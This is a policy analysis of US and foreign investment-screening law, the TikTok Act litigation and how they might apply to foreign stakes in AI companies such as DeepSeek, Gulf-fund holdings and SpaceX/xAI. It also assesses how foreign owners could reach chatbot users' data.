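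A review can take much longer. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61, which restarted the committee's deadlines. Most withdrew because the committee had told them that the deal posed a security risk and they wanted time to consider the conditions it proposed. Government shutdowns also pause the deadlines, and those of 2025 and early 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that some cases had slowed again by August 2026, especially where the committee was negotiating conditions.

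Clearance gives the parties a "safe harbour", meaning CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless they misled it or seriously broke a condition. Without clearance, CFIUS's power to call in a covered deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. An investor that skips a voluntary filing saves some months but risks a review for as long as it holds the stake.

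The law also requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including whether a company has filed, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the committee has cleared a state fund's investment in an AI company, is still reviewing it or has never looked at it.

### The President's power and the limit set by *Ralls*

The President can suspend or prohibit a deal, and can order the buyer to sell if the deal has already closed. To do so, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and must judge that other laws are inadequate. By statute, no court can review that decision.

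This power can reach deals completed years earlier, as the order against the Chinese company Suirui shows. In 2020, Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a Californian maker of video equipment used by American intelligence agencies, without filing. President Trump ordered it to sell in July 2025. According to Compute Law Blog, when Suirui missed the deadline in February 2026, the Justice Department brought the first lawsuit to enforce such an order and asked the court to appoint someone to take over the business and sell it.

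Courts can also require a fair process. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in and around airspace the Navy used for training. Ralls had not filed with CFIUS before closing the deal. CFIUS imposed restrictions, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects but did not show the company the evidence against it.

Ralls sued, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it could hear the company's claim about due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, despite the statutory ban on review. The court held that because Ralls owned the projects, the government had to tell the company what it proposed to do, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond before taking them away. Ralls had not forfeited that right by failing to file in advance.

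The judges in the Ralls case did not question the President's view of the danger, and they allowed the government to keep classified evidence secret. Ralls later settled and sold the projects. A foreign shareholder in an AI company could cite the case to obtain documents and gain some time, but it could not ask a judge to decide that its stake was harmless.

### The America First policy and the latest figures

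The America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of 21 February 2025, promises easier access for investors from allied and partner countries and closer scrutiny of those linked to adversaries. Its list of adversaries adds Cuba and the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro to those covered by the TikTok Act. The memorandum did not amend the statute governing CFIUS, but it directs CFIUS to prefer conditions that an investor can complete within a fixed time over open-ended obligations.

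Pillsbury describes a planned "fast track" to attract allied investors in advanced technology, expressly including sovereign wealth funds, provided they avoid partnering with American adversaries. This became the Known Investor Program, in which CFIUS gathers information about a frequent investor before that investor files.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the proposed criteria do not formally favour particular countries. According to Compute Law Blog, an applicant needs at least three CFIUS filings in the past three years, no directors or officers from an adversary country, and limited adversary ownership. These tests concern who owns and runs the fund, and would be less useful for finding out who it invests with, which is the concern the memorandum raised.

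The programme was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to launch early in 2027 but said it would not "formally change the timetable", according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). Officials hope to save time by examining investors in advance and then concentrating on the terms of each deal.

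The table sets CFIUS's figures for 2025 beside those for 2024, some of which come from Compute Law Blog's summary of the earlier report.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 116 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 49 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions, by year of filing | 2 | 2 |
| Formal inquiries into deals nobody had filed | 76 | 62 |
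| Filings requested after such inquiries | 12 | 9 |
| Mitigation agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |

The committee cleared 67 per cent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, excluding the shutdown. It cleared 15 of the 207 notices after adopting a mitigation agreement or order. Companies abandoned another seven deals because the committee could find no adequate conditions or the companies rejected the conditions it proposed. Prohibitions are rare, but the possibility of one gives CFIUS a strong position in those negotiations.

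Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but refilings inflate that number. When each deal is counted once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada filed the most. The committee is therefore already familiar with Emirati investors, who are the sort of repeat filers the new programme is meant to help.

The committee visited companies half as often while monitoring nearly as many agreements. This drop in site visits is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on conditions to make a foreign stake safe. The autumn shutdown may explain much of the drop, and one year of data is too little to blame the new policy.

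### American powers over services, data and outbound money

For a chatbot run entirely from abroad, the Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services are more useful than CFIUS. They let the department ban or set conditions on technology supplied by companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 Commerce used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The rules could also apply to a Chinese AI service, but they would not cover a minority stake held by an Emirati or Qatari fund, because neither country is a designated adversary.

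The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) applies to deals that give China and other countries of concern access to large sets of American data. It also covers deals with foreign companies at least half owned by entities from those countries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025). The rule, which took effect in April 2025, prohibits the sale of covered data to these buyers. It allows supplier, employment and investment agreements that give them access to the data, but only if the parties follow set security requirements. For health or financial data, the rule generally applies to data on more than 10,000 people.

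An AI company that hired a Chinese-owned contractor to process its users' medical conversations could well be covered. One person typing symptoms into a Chinese chatbot would not meet the bulk threshold. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from transferring sensitive data to adversaries, but an AI developer that does not sell its users' data is unlikely to count as a broker.

The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, would require Americans to report some investments in Chinese technology companies, including AI developers, and would prohibit others. The proposal would put into effect a law that Congress passed in December 2025, replacing a programme that had rested on an executive order and received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National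 Security Review* (2026) puts the deadline for final rules at about March 2027. The rules could affect an American venture fund that wants to back a Chinese model developer, but they would give the government no power over Gulf investment in Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have drawn the boundaries differently, both in whether they name AI and in how they treat a deal that has closed.

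| Law | Is AI named? | Can the government undo a closed deal? |
|---|---|---|
| United States: CFIUS | Not in the test for a sensitive business | Yes, with no time limit unless CFIUS has cleared it |
| United Kingdom: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Yes | Yes, generally if called in within five years |
| European Union: revised screening regulation | Yes | Depends on national law |
| China: foreign investment security review measures | No, but "key technologies" are covered | Yes |

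The British law is clearer about AI than the American one. When it took effect in January 2022, its regulations named AI among 17 sensitive sectors in which an investor must get approval before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company's shares or votes. The definition covers AI used for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security, and a general-purpose model could do most of this work. A deal that needed approval but closed without it is void.

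Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give an investor material influence over a company's policy. They can generally do this up to five years after a deal is completed, but must act within six months of learning about it. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory whose takeover it had completed the year before.

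The Act covers some technology transfers that CFIUS's powers would not. In 2022 the government stopped a Chinese company from licensing image-sensing technology from the University of Manchester, although the deal involved no purchase of shares. An exclusive licence to a model's weights could fall under the same power. The American regulations, by contrast, do not treat a licence to use military-vehicle technology as an acquisition of a business.

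The revised EU regulation, which negotiators agreed on in December 2025, requires every member state to screen foreign investment in a common set of sensitive sectors, including AI. National governments still make the final decision, so an investor in the French developer Mistral would deal with the French government rather than the European Commission. National systems have been uneven. Croatia introduced a screening law in November 2025 but had not yet put it into operation at the start of 2026, according to White & Case. The Commission's original proposal would have let governments open cases on their own initiative for at least 15 months after a deal closed, compared with five years in Britain.

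China's measures, in force since January 2021, cover foreign investments that give the investor actual control of a business in important information technology, key technologies and certain other fields. Those terms are broad enough to include AI without naming it. Officials can order an investor to sell its shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Chinese law makes their decision final, with no counterpart to *Ralls*.

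China used these powers in April 2026 to block Meta's purchase of Manus, its first disclosed prohibition under the regime. Manus had moved its corporate structure to Singapore and the Cayman Islands. Dechert reports that the authorities instead examined where the technology came from, how the intellectual property had left China and where the engineering team had developed. CFIUS has no comparable power over companies that leave the United States. Under its regulations, a company with no operations, staff or assets in the United States is not an American business, even if its technology was invented there.

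## How the TikTok law survived in court and what would carry over to AI

CFIUS became involved with TikTok because ByteDance had bought a business operating in America. That business was Musical.ly, a Chinese-founded video app that operated mainly in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2024). ByteDance relaunched it as TikTok in 2018, and CFIUS began asking about the purchase in 2019. On 1 August 2020, CFIUS concluded that TikTok could not do enough to reduce the risk and referred the deal to President Trump.

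### From the 2020 orders to the 2024 Act

In August 2020, Trump used two separate powers against ByteDance. On 6 August he invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, to prohibit certain transactions with the company. On 14 August he used the CFIUS statute to order ByteDance to sell the assets that support TikTok's American service.

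Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the emergency restrictions before they took effect, finding that the restrictions exceeded the President's authority. The emergency statute does not let a President restrict the exchange of informational materials, such as films and publications, and much of what people post on TikTok qualifies. The Commerce Department's technology rules, the most likely existing tool against a foreign chatbot, rest on a 2019 order under the same statute, so the chatbot's owner could argue that its answers are informational materials too.

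ByteDance also challenged the order to sell. In February 2021 the court put that case on hold so the new Biden administration could negotiate. The two sides spent about two years on a draft security agreement under which ByteDance would have kept TikTok, but officials rejected the final version because they did not trust the company to comply and doubted they could verify its compliance.

Congress then wrote a new law. *House Report 118-417* noted that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for over a century but had no equivalent law for apps. The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024. The Senate approved it by 79 to 18 as part of a larger spending package, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) calls it the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the American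 market.

### How the Act works

The TikTok Act bars app stores and internet hosts in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" (text in Counsel Stack, *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024). It does not directly order a sale, but the owner can avoid or lift the ban by selling.

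An app store or host that breaks the ban can be fined up to $5,000 for each American user who reached the app as a result. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the maximum fine for carrying it was $850 billion, enough to deter even a large company. The Act does not allow the government to pursue individual users.

The ban can apply to an app in two ways. The Act names ByteDance and TikTok and covers any app they operate, directly or through subsidiaries. For any other company's app, the President must determine that its operator is a "covered company", that a foreign adversary controls the operator, and that the operator poses a significant threat to national security. The President must first publish a notice and, at least 30 days before the determination, send Congress a public report on the danger and the assets the owner would have to sell. No President had used this route by December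 2024, when the appeals court ruled on the Act.

A company counts as adversary-controlled if it has its headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country, or is organised under that country's laws. It also counts if people or companies based in such countries own at least 20 per cent of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control.

The ban begins 270 days after an app is designated. ByteDance's 270 days started when Biden signed the Act and ended on 19 January 2025. Under the general route, at least 300 days would pass between the report to Congress and the ban. The President can extend the period once, by up to 90 days, but only by certifying that there is a path to a sale, significant progress towards it and binding legal agreements to complete it.

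A sale counts as a qualified divestiture only if the President determines that no foreign adversary will control the app afterwards. The President must also determine that the sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former affiliates that remain under adversary control, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The second condition can be harder to meet. Lawfare identified it as the central problem in the TikTok negotiations, after reports that ByteDance would lease a copy of its algorithm to the new owners. An owner that misses the deadline can still sell later and bring the app back.

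### The appeals court accepts both of the government's reasons

TikTok, ByteDance and several groups of users challenged the Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued mainly that it violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government justified the law by saying that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data and to secretly change what they saw on the app.

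Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction on speech serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding and requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), two of the three judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the Act satisfied it on both of the government's national-security justifications, which were countering China's collection of Americans' data and its ability to covertly manipulate content on TikTok.

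The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on what ByteDance and TikTok had done elsewhere, including censoring content outside China at the Chinese government's request. The judges noted that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders.

The judges also rejected the claim that the Act was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. They held that the forced sale was a response to a security risk and that ByteDance could return to the market at any time by selling. They also found that the government had not taken TikTok's property without compensation. China's own export restrictions were one of the main obstacles to a sale, and the judges refused to let an adversary's laws make an American statute unconstitutional. The owner of a Chinese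 AI model would probably get the same answer if Beijing blocked the model's sale.

Chief Judge Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He traced limits on foreign control of communications back to the Radio Act of 1912. A 1927 law denied radio licences to companies that had a foreign director or a fifth of their stock owned by foreigners, the same fraction as in the TikTok Act.

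### The Supreme Court relies on data alone

The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and upheld the Act a week later, two days before the ban was due to begin. No justice dissented, and the Court ruled on narrower grounds than the appeals court had.

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The Act regulated who controlled a company, and TikTok's lawyers could not point to a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct restriction on speech. But the justices accepted that a ban would burden the expression of 170 million users.

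The justices then applied intermediate scrutiny because the Act did not single out any topic or opinion, and its aim of keeping personal data from China was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. They declined to decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have required strict scrutiny. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone, citing a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with data.

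TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices accepted the government's contrary view as a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long record of collecting data on Americans and laws that oblige Chinese companies to help its intelligence services. They did not require the government to prove that China had already demanded the data or that a sale was the least restrictive solution. This deference is probably the most useful part of the ruling for anyone defending a future restriction on a foreign AI company.

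The government also submitted classified evidence, but both courts decided the case on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see the classified evidence.

The justices called their holding narrow and said that TikTok's size, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently. They wrote that a law aimed at another speaker would need "a distinct inquiry". A lower court could therefore follow their method in an AI case, but it could not assume the same result.

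Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch wrote separately. Sotomayor saw no need to assume that the First Amendment applied, because earlier cases left no doubt that it did. Gorsuch had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral, and he was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's argument about manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. He voted to uphold the Act because he found the government's interest in protecting Americans' data compelling, including the data of people who had never used TikTok but appeared in a user's contact list. He doubted whether the law would work, since an adversary might replace one surveillance app with another.

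The ban took effect on 19 January, but Trump returned to office the next day and ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that his order did not cite the Act's provision for an extension or report any progress towards a sale. A joint venture with majority American ownership took over the business in 2026.

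### What critics say about the rulings

Many free-speech scholars thought the courts had been too trusting. In *TikTok v. Garland Opens the Door to Global Censorship*, Chander, Hans and Lee (2025) warned that governments could now invoke national security to police speech on platforms. In *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, Goldman (2025) expected the decision to affect the rest of the internet more than TikTok.

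The most specific complaint concerns motive. Some members of Congress had openly objected to the views they saw on TikTok, but the appeals court dismissed their statements as "stray comments". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Supreme Court Must Intervene in the TikTok Case* argued that these statements should have led the court to strike down the law, especially since the Justice Department had itself cited posts about Taiwan as a danger.

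The D.C. Circuit answered that a new owner could show exactly the same videos, and that Americans could still read and share Chinese propaganda if they wanted to. The law removed only China's ability to secretly manipulate which videos they saw. The Supreme Court avoided most of the dispute over content by relying on the concern about China collecting Americans' data. But its claim that Congress would have acted for that reason alone is hard to test, because the concerns about data and content were both real and widely shared.

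In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, Arun (2026) makes a different objection and extends it to chatbots. She argues that changing an app's owner changes how the app develops, and that people who never use the app are affected when its rivals copy it. American companies copied TikTok's short videos, for example, and DeepSeek's engineers found new methods because they had limited access to advanced chips. She would regulate the harmful practices of foreign apps but leave Americans free to use the apps.

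Defenders of the law reply that such limits are ordinary. An article in The Nation (2025) pointed out that the United States routinely keeps foreign adversaries out of radio and television. Arun counters that the radio rules arose mainly because frequencies were scarce and foreign stations might interfere with military signals. That is only partly right. Srinivasan quoted the Navy's 1934 warning to Congress that foreign-controlled stations could spread "subversive propaganda" and be used for espionage. He also cited limits on foreign control of telephone and data lines, which don't depend on scarce frequencies.

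### Three AI cases

The TikTok precedent seems to apply quite differently to a Gulf state fund that owns a few per cent of an American developer, to DeepSeek, and to SpaceX, which has hidden Chinese investors.

| Question | TikTok | Gulf fund's minority stake | DeepSeek | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the foreign owner's home state a designated adversary? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for some small holders |
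| Does an adversary control the company under the Act? | Yes | No | Yes | No, judging by the known holdings |
| Could the home state compel the foreign owner? | Yes | Yes, it owns the fund | Yes | Yes, if the holder is based there |
| Does the foreign owner hold users' data? | Yes | Not through shares alone | Yes | No sign of it |
| Is the operator a covered company? | Named in the Act, so no test | Depends on the product | Doubtful | Very probably, through X |

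### Adversary status and control

The Act could not apply to a Gulf fund even if the fund bought an entire AI company. Its definition of an adversary covers only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Only Congress, not the President, could add a country, because the list is part of another statute. CFIUS's authority is not limited to particular countries.

The adversary label also helped the government in court. The justices named the "adversary relationship" identified by Congress as one of the features that set the Act apart from ordinary regulation. If Congress passed a similar law against the United Arab Emirates, whose investors the administration has been trying to attract, the government's lawyers would have to explain why a partner in trade and defence should be treated like China.

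DeepSeek is a Chinese company with its headquarters in China, so it meets the control test without any calculation of shareholdings.

SpaceX almost certainly does not meet the test. Even if a dozen investors from China, Hong Kong or Russia had each put in $40 million, the largest known sum, their combined stake would have been about 1.4 per cent of the company's 2019 value, far below the 20 per cent threshold. Other holders may remain hidden, but to reach the threshold they would have had to acquire an enormous amount of stock unnoticed. SpaceX would also meet the test if Chinese investors could direct its decisions, but no evidence of that has come to light.

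### What a home government could compel

The Chinese state owned very little of TikTok. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state-backed investor held 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, along with a board seat. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, owned 21 per cent of the parent company. The courts were more concerned with Chinese laws on access to company data and with how closely TikTok and ByteDance worked together. The appeals court also cited a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance that included at least 138 employees in Beijing.

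This reasoning applies even more directly to DeepSeek. TikTok had an American subsidiary and hosted the American version of its platform in a cloud run by the US company Oracle, which gave its lawyers some basis for argument. DeepSeek runs its chatbot from China. *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response* also describes login code in the chatbot linked to computer systems owned by China Mobile, a state company.

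Abu Dhabi doesn't need a special law to give instructions to a fund it owns. But ByteDance wrote TikTok's software and had access to its data, whereas a small shareholder in Anthropic doesn't write the company's software or have access to its data. To rely on the TikTok precedent, the government would have to show that the fund had a further right or contract that exposed something sensitive. Otherwise it would be relying on the owner's identity alone, and neither court upheld the Act on that basis.

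The Chinese government could order a Chinese investor in SpaceX to hand over whatever it had learned. That might include business plans or technical details from a site visit, but there is no evidence that it would include users' conversations. The fear of mass data collection, which decided the TikTok case, would therefore not justify action against these investors. The US government would need to rely on the risk to military and commercial secrets, which defence-contractor rules and CFIUS are better suited to address.

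### Is a chatbot a covered company?

The general route applies only to an operator whose app meets four conditions. The app must let people create accounts to generate, share and view content. It must have had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months. It must also let at least some users produce or distribute content that other users can see, and let at least some view what others have produced.

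A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit the last two conditions. The newsletter writer pamannai, in *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the US*, concluded that DeepSeek therefore falls outside the Act. TikTok (2025) told the Supreme Court that the Act covers only apps with user-generated or user-shared content, and cited this as evidence that Congress was targeting speech.

The exclusion may not hold. The Act requires only that "1 or more users" can share content with others, and many chatbots let people publish a conversation through a link, while some offer group chats. A President could argue that either feature is enough, and the company would reply that Congress clearly had social media in mind. No court has decided the question, and the company could weaken the government's case by removing the feature.

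Because the Act names ByteDance, the President does not need to show that the company's apps, including its chatbots, meet the four conditions. ByteDance makes Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, and an American app store that carried it could already be breaking the law. The sale of TikTok's American business does not appear to change this, since the exemption covers only the app that was sold. The appeals court rejected an argument that covering CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, made the Act too broad.

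Among AI developers, SpaceX most clearly meets the four conditions, because it owns the social network X through xAI. It falls outside the Act only because no foreign adversary controls it.

Even if DeepSeek were covered, the ban would be less effective than it was against TikTok. The Act applies to app stores and hosts operating inside the United States. A video service needs servers near its users, but a chatbot sends mostly text and can run from abroad, so Americans could still reach it through a web browser. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, so American companies can run its models themselves without becoming adversary-controlled.

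A qualified divestiture would also be awkward. A buyer could take a copy of the weights, but the ban on operational relationships would probably stop it from getting later versions from the Chinese developer. At the current pace of AI progress, the model would soon be out of date unless the buyer could train new versions itself.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit brought by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 a federal trial judge allowed most of the case to continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.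 She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and it does not bind other judges.

Both sides could cite an earlier Supreme Court case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression when it followed the company's own content rules, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers reflect rules written by its staff, and the government could reply that nobody at the company chose the words.

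Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek would have a weaker claim than TikTok's Californian subsidiary did, though its American users would have a stronger one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. Arun wants courts to build on that case and protect access to foreign apps as well as foreign ideas.

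A law based on data collection may survive in court even if the First Amendment applies. The justices assumed that TikTok was entitled to First Amendment protection and upheld the Act anyway. The data argument would be at least as strong for a Chinese-owned chatbot with a comparable number of users, because of what people confide to chatbots.

Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech would matter much more if Congress acted because of what the chatbot said. A ban on DeepSeek for repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan would target a viewpoint, so the government would face strict scrutiny if the output were speech. In the TikTok case, the appeals court accepted the government's argument about secret manipulation under that standard, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it and Gorsuch has signalled his opposition. Lawmakers who want a restriction to survive should therefore base their case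 on data collection and be careful about what they say in public.

A forced sale of a Gulf fund's shares would raise fewer speech problems, because the AI company would keep operating under the same managers and its users would notice no difference. An order to shut down an American developer over a few hidden shareholders would be far harder to defend, since the government could require those shareholders to sell instead.

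In all three cases, the government would also need evidence it could make public. The D.C. Circuit called its decision "fact-bound" and gave weight to years of investigation by Congress and two administrations, including at least 14 meetings or calls with TikTok about the draft agreement. The government has published no comparable record on DeepSeek or on any Gulf fund's stake in an AI company.

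## Judging the risk to user data

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok Act because it accepted a forecast that China might make ByteDance hand over TikTok's data on Americans. To make a similar forecast about an AI company, a reviewer has to establish what user data the company keeps and how a foreign owner could get it. Conversations with AI assistants are often more revealing than anything on TikTok, but they are far harder for a minority shareholder to get than for a parent company.

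### What TikTok collects and what an AI assistant holds

The justices cited reports that TikTok collects users' age, phone number, precise location, contacts and private messages, and records which videos they watch. If users share their phone's contact list, TikTok can read everything in it, including job titles and notes. The government feared that China could use such data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

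TikTok has to infer much of what it knows about a person's private life. Someone who watches a dozen videos about divorce may be planning one, or may just like the videos. An AI assistant has less need to infer, because users who ask it about divorce tend to supply their spouse's name, the value of the house and the letter from the other side's lawyer.

| Information | TikTok | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
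| Location | Precise, if the phone allows it | Usually approximate |
| Contacts | Phone contacts, followers, messages | People the user mentions, and correspondents if the user connects an email account |
| Health, money and legal trouble | Mostly inferences from viewing | The user's own account, often with documents |
| Work | Little | Source code, contracts, drafts |
| Future plans | Little | Calendar entries, and questions about decisions the user has not yet made |
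| Past activity | Viewing record | Old conversations and saved memories |

An intelligence service would learn more from TikTok's data about where a person was on a given day, and more from an AI assistant's records about what the person was working on or worried about.

Two newer features increase the amount of personal data that AI companies hold. Memory saves facts from earlier conversations, which leaves a summary of each user on the company's servers. Connectors let an assistant read a user's email, files or calendar. The company may then hold copies of whatever the assistant has read, including messages from people who have never used it. It may also hold an access token that lets its servers retrieve more.

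ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025, according to OpenAI, compared with 170 million TikTok users in the United States. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). This designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union.

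DeepSeek is much smaller than TikTok in the West. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) cites Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China and 43 per cent in Russia, but found that regulatory friction had kept its Western share low. A reviewer should therefore not assume that DeepSeek holds as much Western data as TikTok. Even a few users can raise concern, however, if they have sensitive jobs. Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot for about two days in January 2025 before the department blocked it.

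How long a company keeps conversations also matters, because a new owner gets whatever is still on the servers. In August 2025 Anthropic extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who let it train on their conversations. Business contracts often set shorter periods and rule out training, so a reviewer should ask about consumers and business customers separately.

### How an owner could reach the data

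A government can order a company to hand over data, but the company can supply only what it holds or can obtain. ByteDance could obtain TikTok's data. If Qatar ordered its sovereign wealth fund to supply data on Claude's users, the fund couldn't do so, because it has only investor reports.

Companies face legal orders over user data in America as well as in China. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The publishers had to ask in open court and OpenAI could object, whereas a Chinese company would have much less chance of resisting its own intelligence services. But the order shows that the law of the country where a company operates overrides its deletion policy.

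An owner's staff may also look at user data without a government asking them to. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which employees said engineers in China had access to American users' data. That year, members of ByteDance's internal audit team tried to find out who was leaking to the press. They looked up the IP addresses of journalists' TikTok accounts to see whether the journalists had been near any ByteDance employees. The journalists included a Financial Times reporter and a former BuzzFeed reporter who had moved to Forbes.

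The search did not find the leakers. When Forbes reported the surveillance plans in October 2022, TikTok replied that nobody had ever used the app to target journalists. In December, ByteDance admitted what had happened and dismissed four employees, two in China and two in the United States.

No evidence has emerged that the Chinese government was involved. The incident is still the best evidence that a parent company's staff can misuse a subsidiary's data, because ByteDance admitted it and the targets were specific people. Keeping the data in America would not have been enough to prevent it, since half the dismissed employees worked there. AI companies also let some employees read conversations, for example to investigate misuse, and a search for one journalist's account could reveal drafts and the names of sources.

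Shared engineering systems can give a parent company routine access to user data. The government told the Supreme Court that ByteDance trained TikTok's recommendation algorithm in China on American users' data and would not agree to stop. An AI developer that trains on conversations would face the same problem if its parent's engineers built the models. Even if it stored the conversations in another country, the engineers would still want to use them.

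Finally, a company that is sold or goes bankrupt can pass its data to a new owner. The table compares what each kind of owner can do.

| Route | Parent company | Minority shareholder with only its shares | What would change the shareholder's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the home government | Can fetch the data or instruct the subsidiary | Can hand over only what investors receive | A contract to host or process data |
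| Staff access | Its employees may have working accounts | None | Staff on loan, or a joint engineering team |
| Shared engineering systems | Common | None | A research partnership that uses conversation logs |
| Sale or bankruptcy | Chooses the buyer and may keep a copy | Can bid, as anyone can | A right to buy first, or a loan secured on the company's assets |

A stake in a company can bring foreign shareholders little access to user data, and ByteDance is an example. According to the Congressional Research Service, its foreign shareholders hold shares in a Cayman Islands company that has contracts with the Chinese firm holding the core assets. They get a share of the revenue without directly owning any of those assets, and no evidence has emerged that they could read Chinese users' messages.

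The Chinese state investor that held 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary was better placed to obtain user data than an Emirati fund investing in an American company. It had a board seat, and its money came from a fund to which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had contributed. The regulator already had power over ByteDance, whereas an Emirati fund has no comparable power over an American company.

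### What regulators found at DeepSeek

South Korea's privacy regulator published the most detailed findings on DeepSeek. The chatbot launched there on 15 January 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads a month later. During that month, the company sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

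One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. Volcano received the text of users' prompts and technical data about their devices. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers were necessary for security and to improve the service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported that the regulator saw no need to send whole prompts.

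The regulator estimated that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users, but that figure is doubtful. It equals DeepSeek's daily users in South Korea, around 50,000, multiplied by 30 days. If the regulator calculated it that way, it counted someone who used the chatbot every day as 30 users. The regulator may also have missed some people, since existing users kept their access after February and DeepSeek did not block new transfers until 10 April.

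Renting cloud services from another company is normal, and the findings do not show that the Chinese government read the prompts. DeepSeek was wrong to send more data than it needed to and to do so without telling anyone. Volcano received the data as a supplier, so a reviewer looking only at DeepSeek's shareholders would have missed the transfer.

The case also shows why a privacy policy is poor evidence of what a company collects. In its original policy, DeepSeek said it recorded "keystroke patterns and rhythms", a phrase that also appears in TikTok's draft security agreement. DeepSeek told the Korean regulator that it had never collected such data and had written the policy before deciding what to collect. The policy also omitted transfers to Volcano that had taken place.

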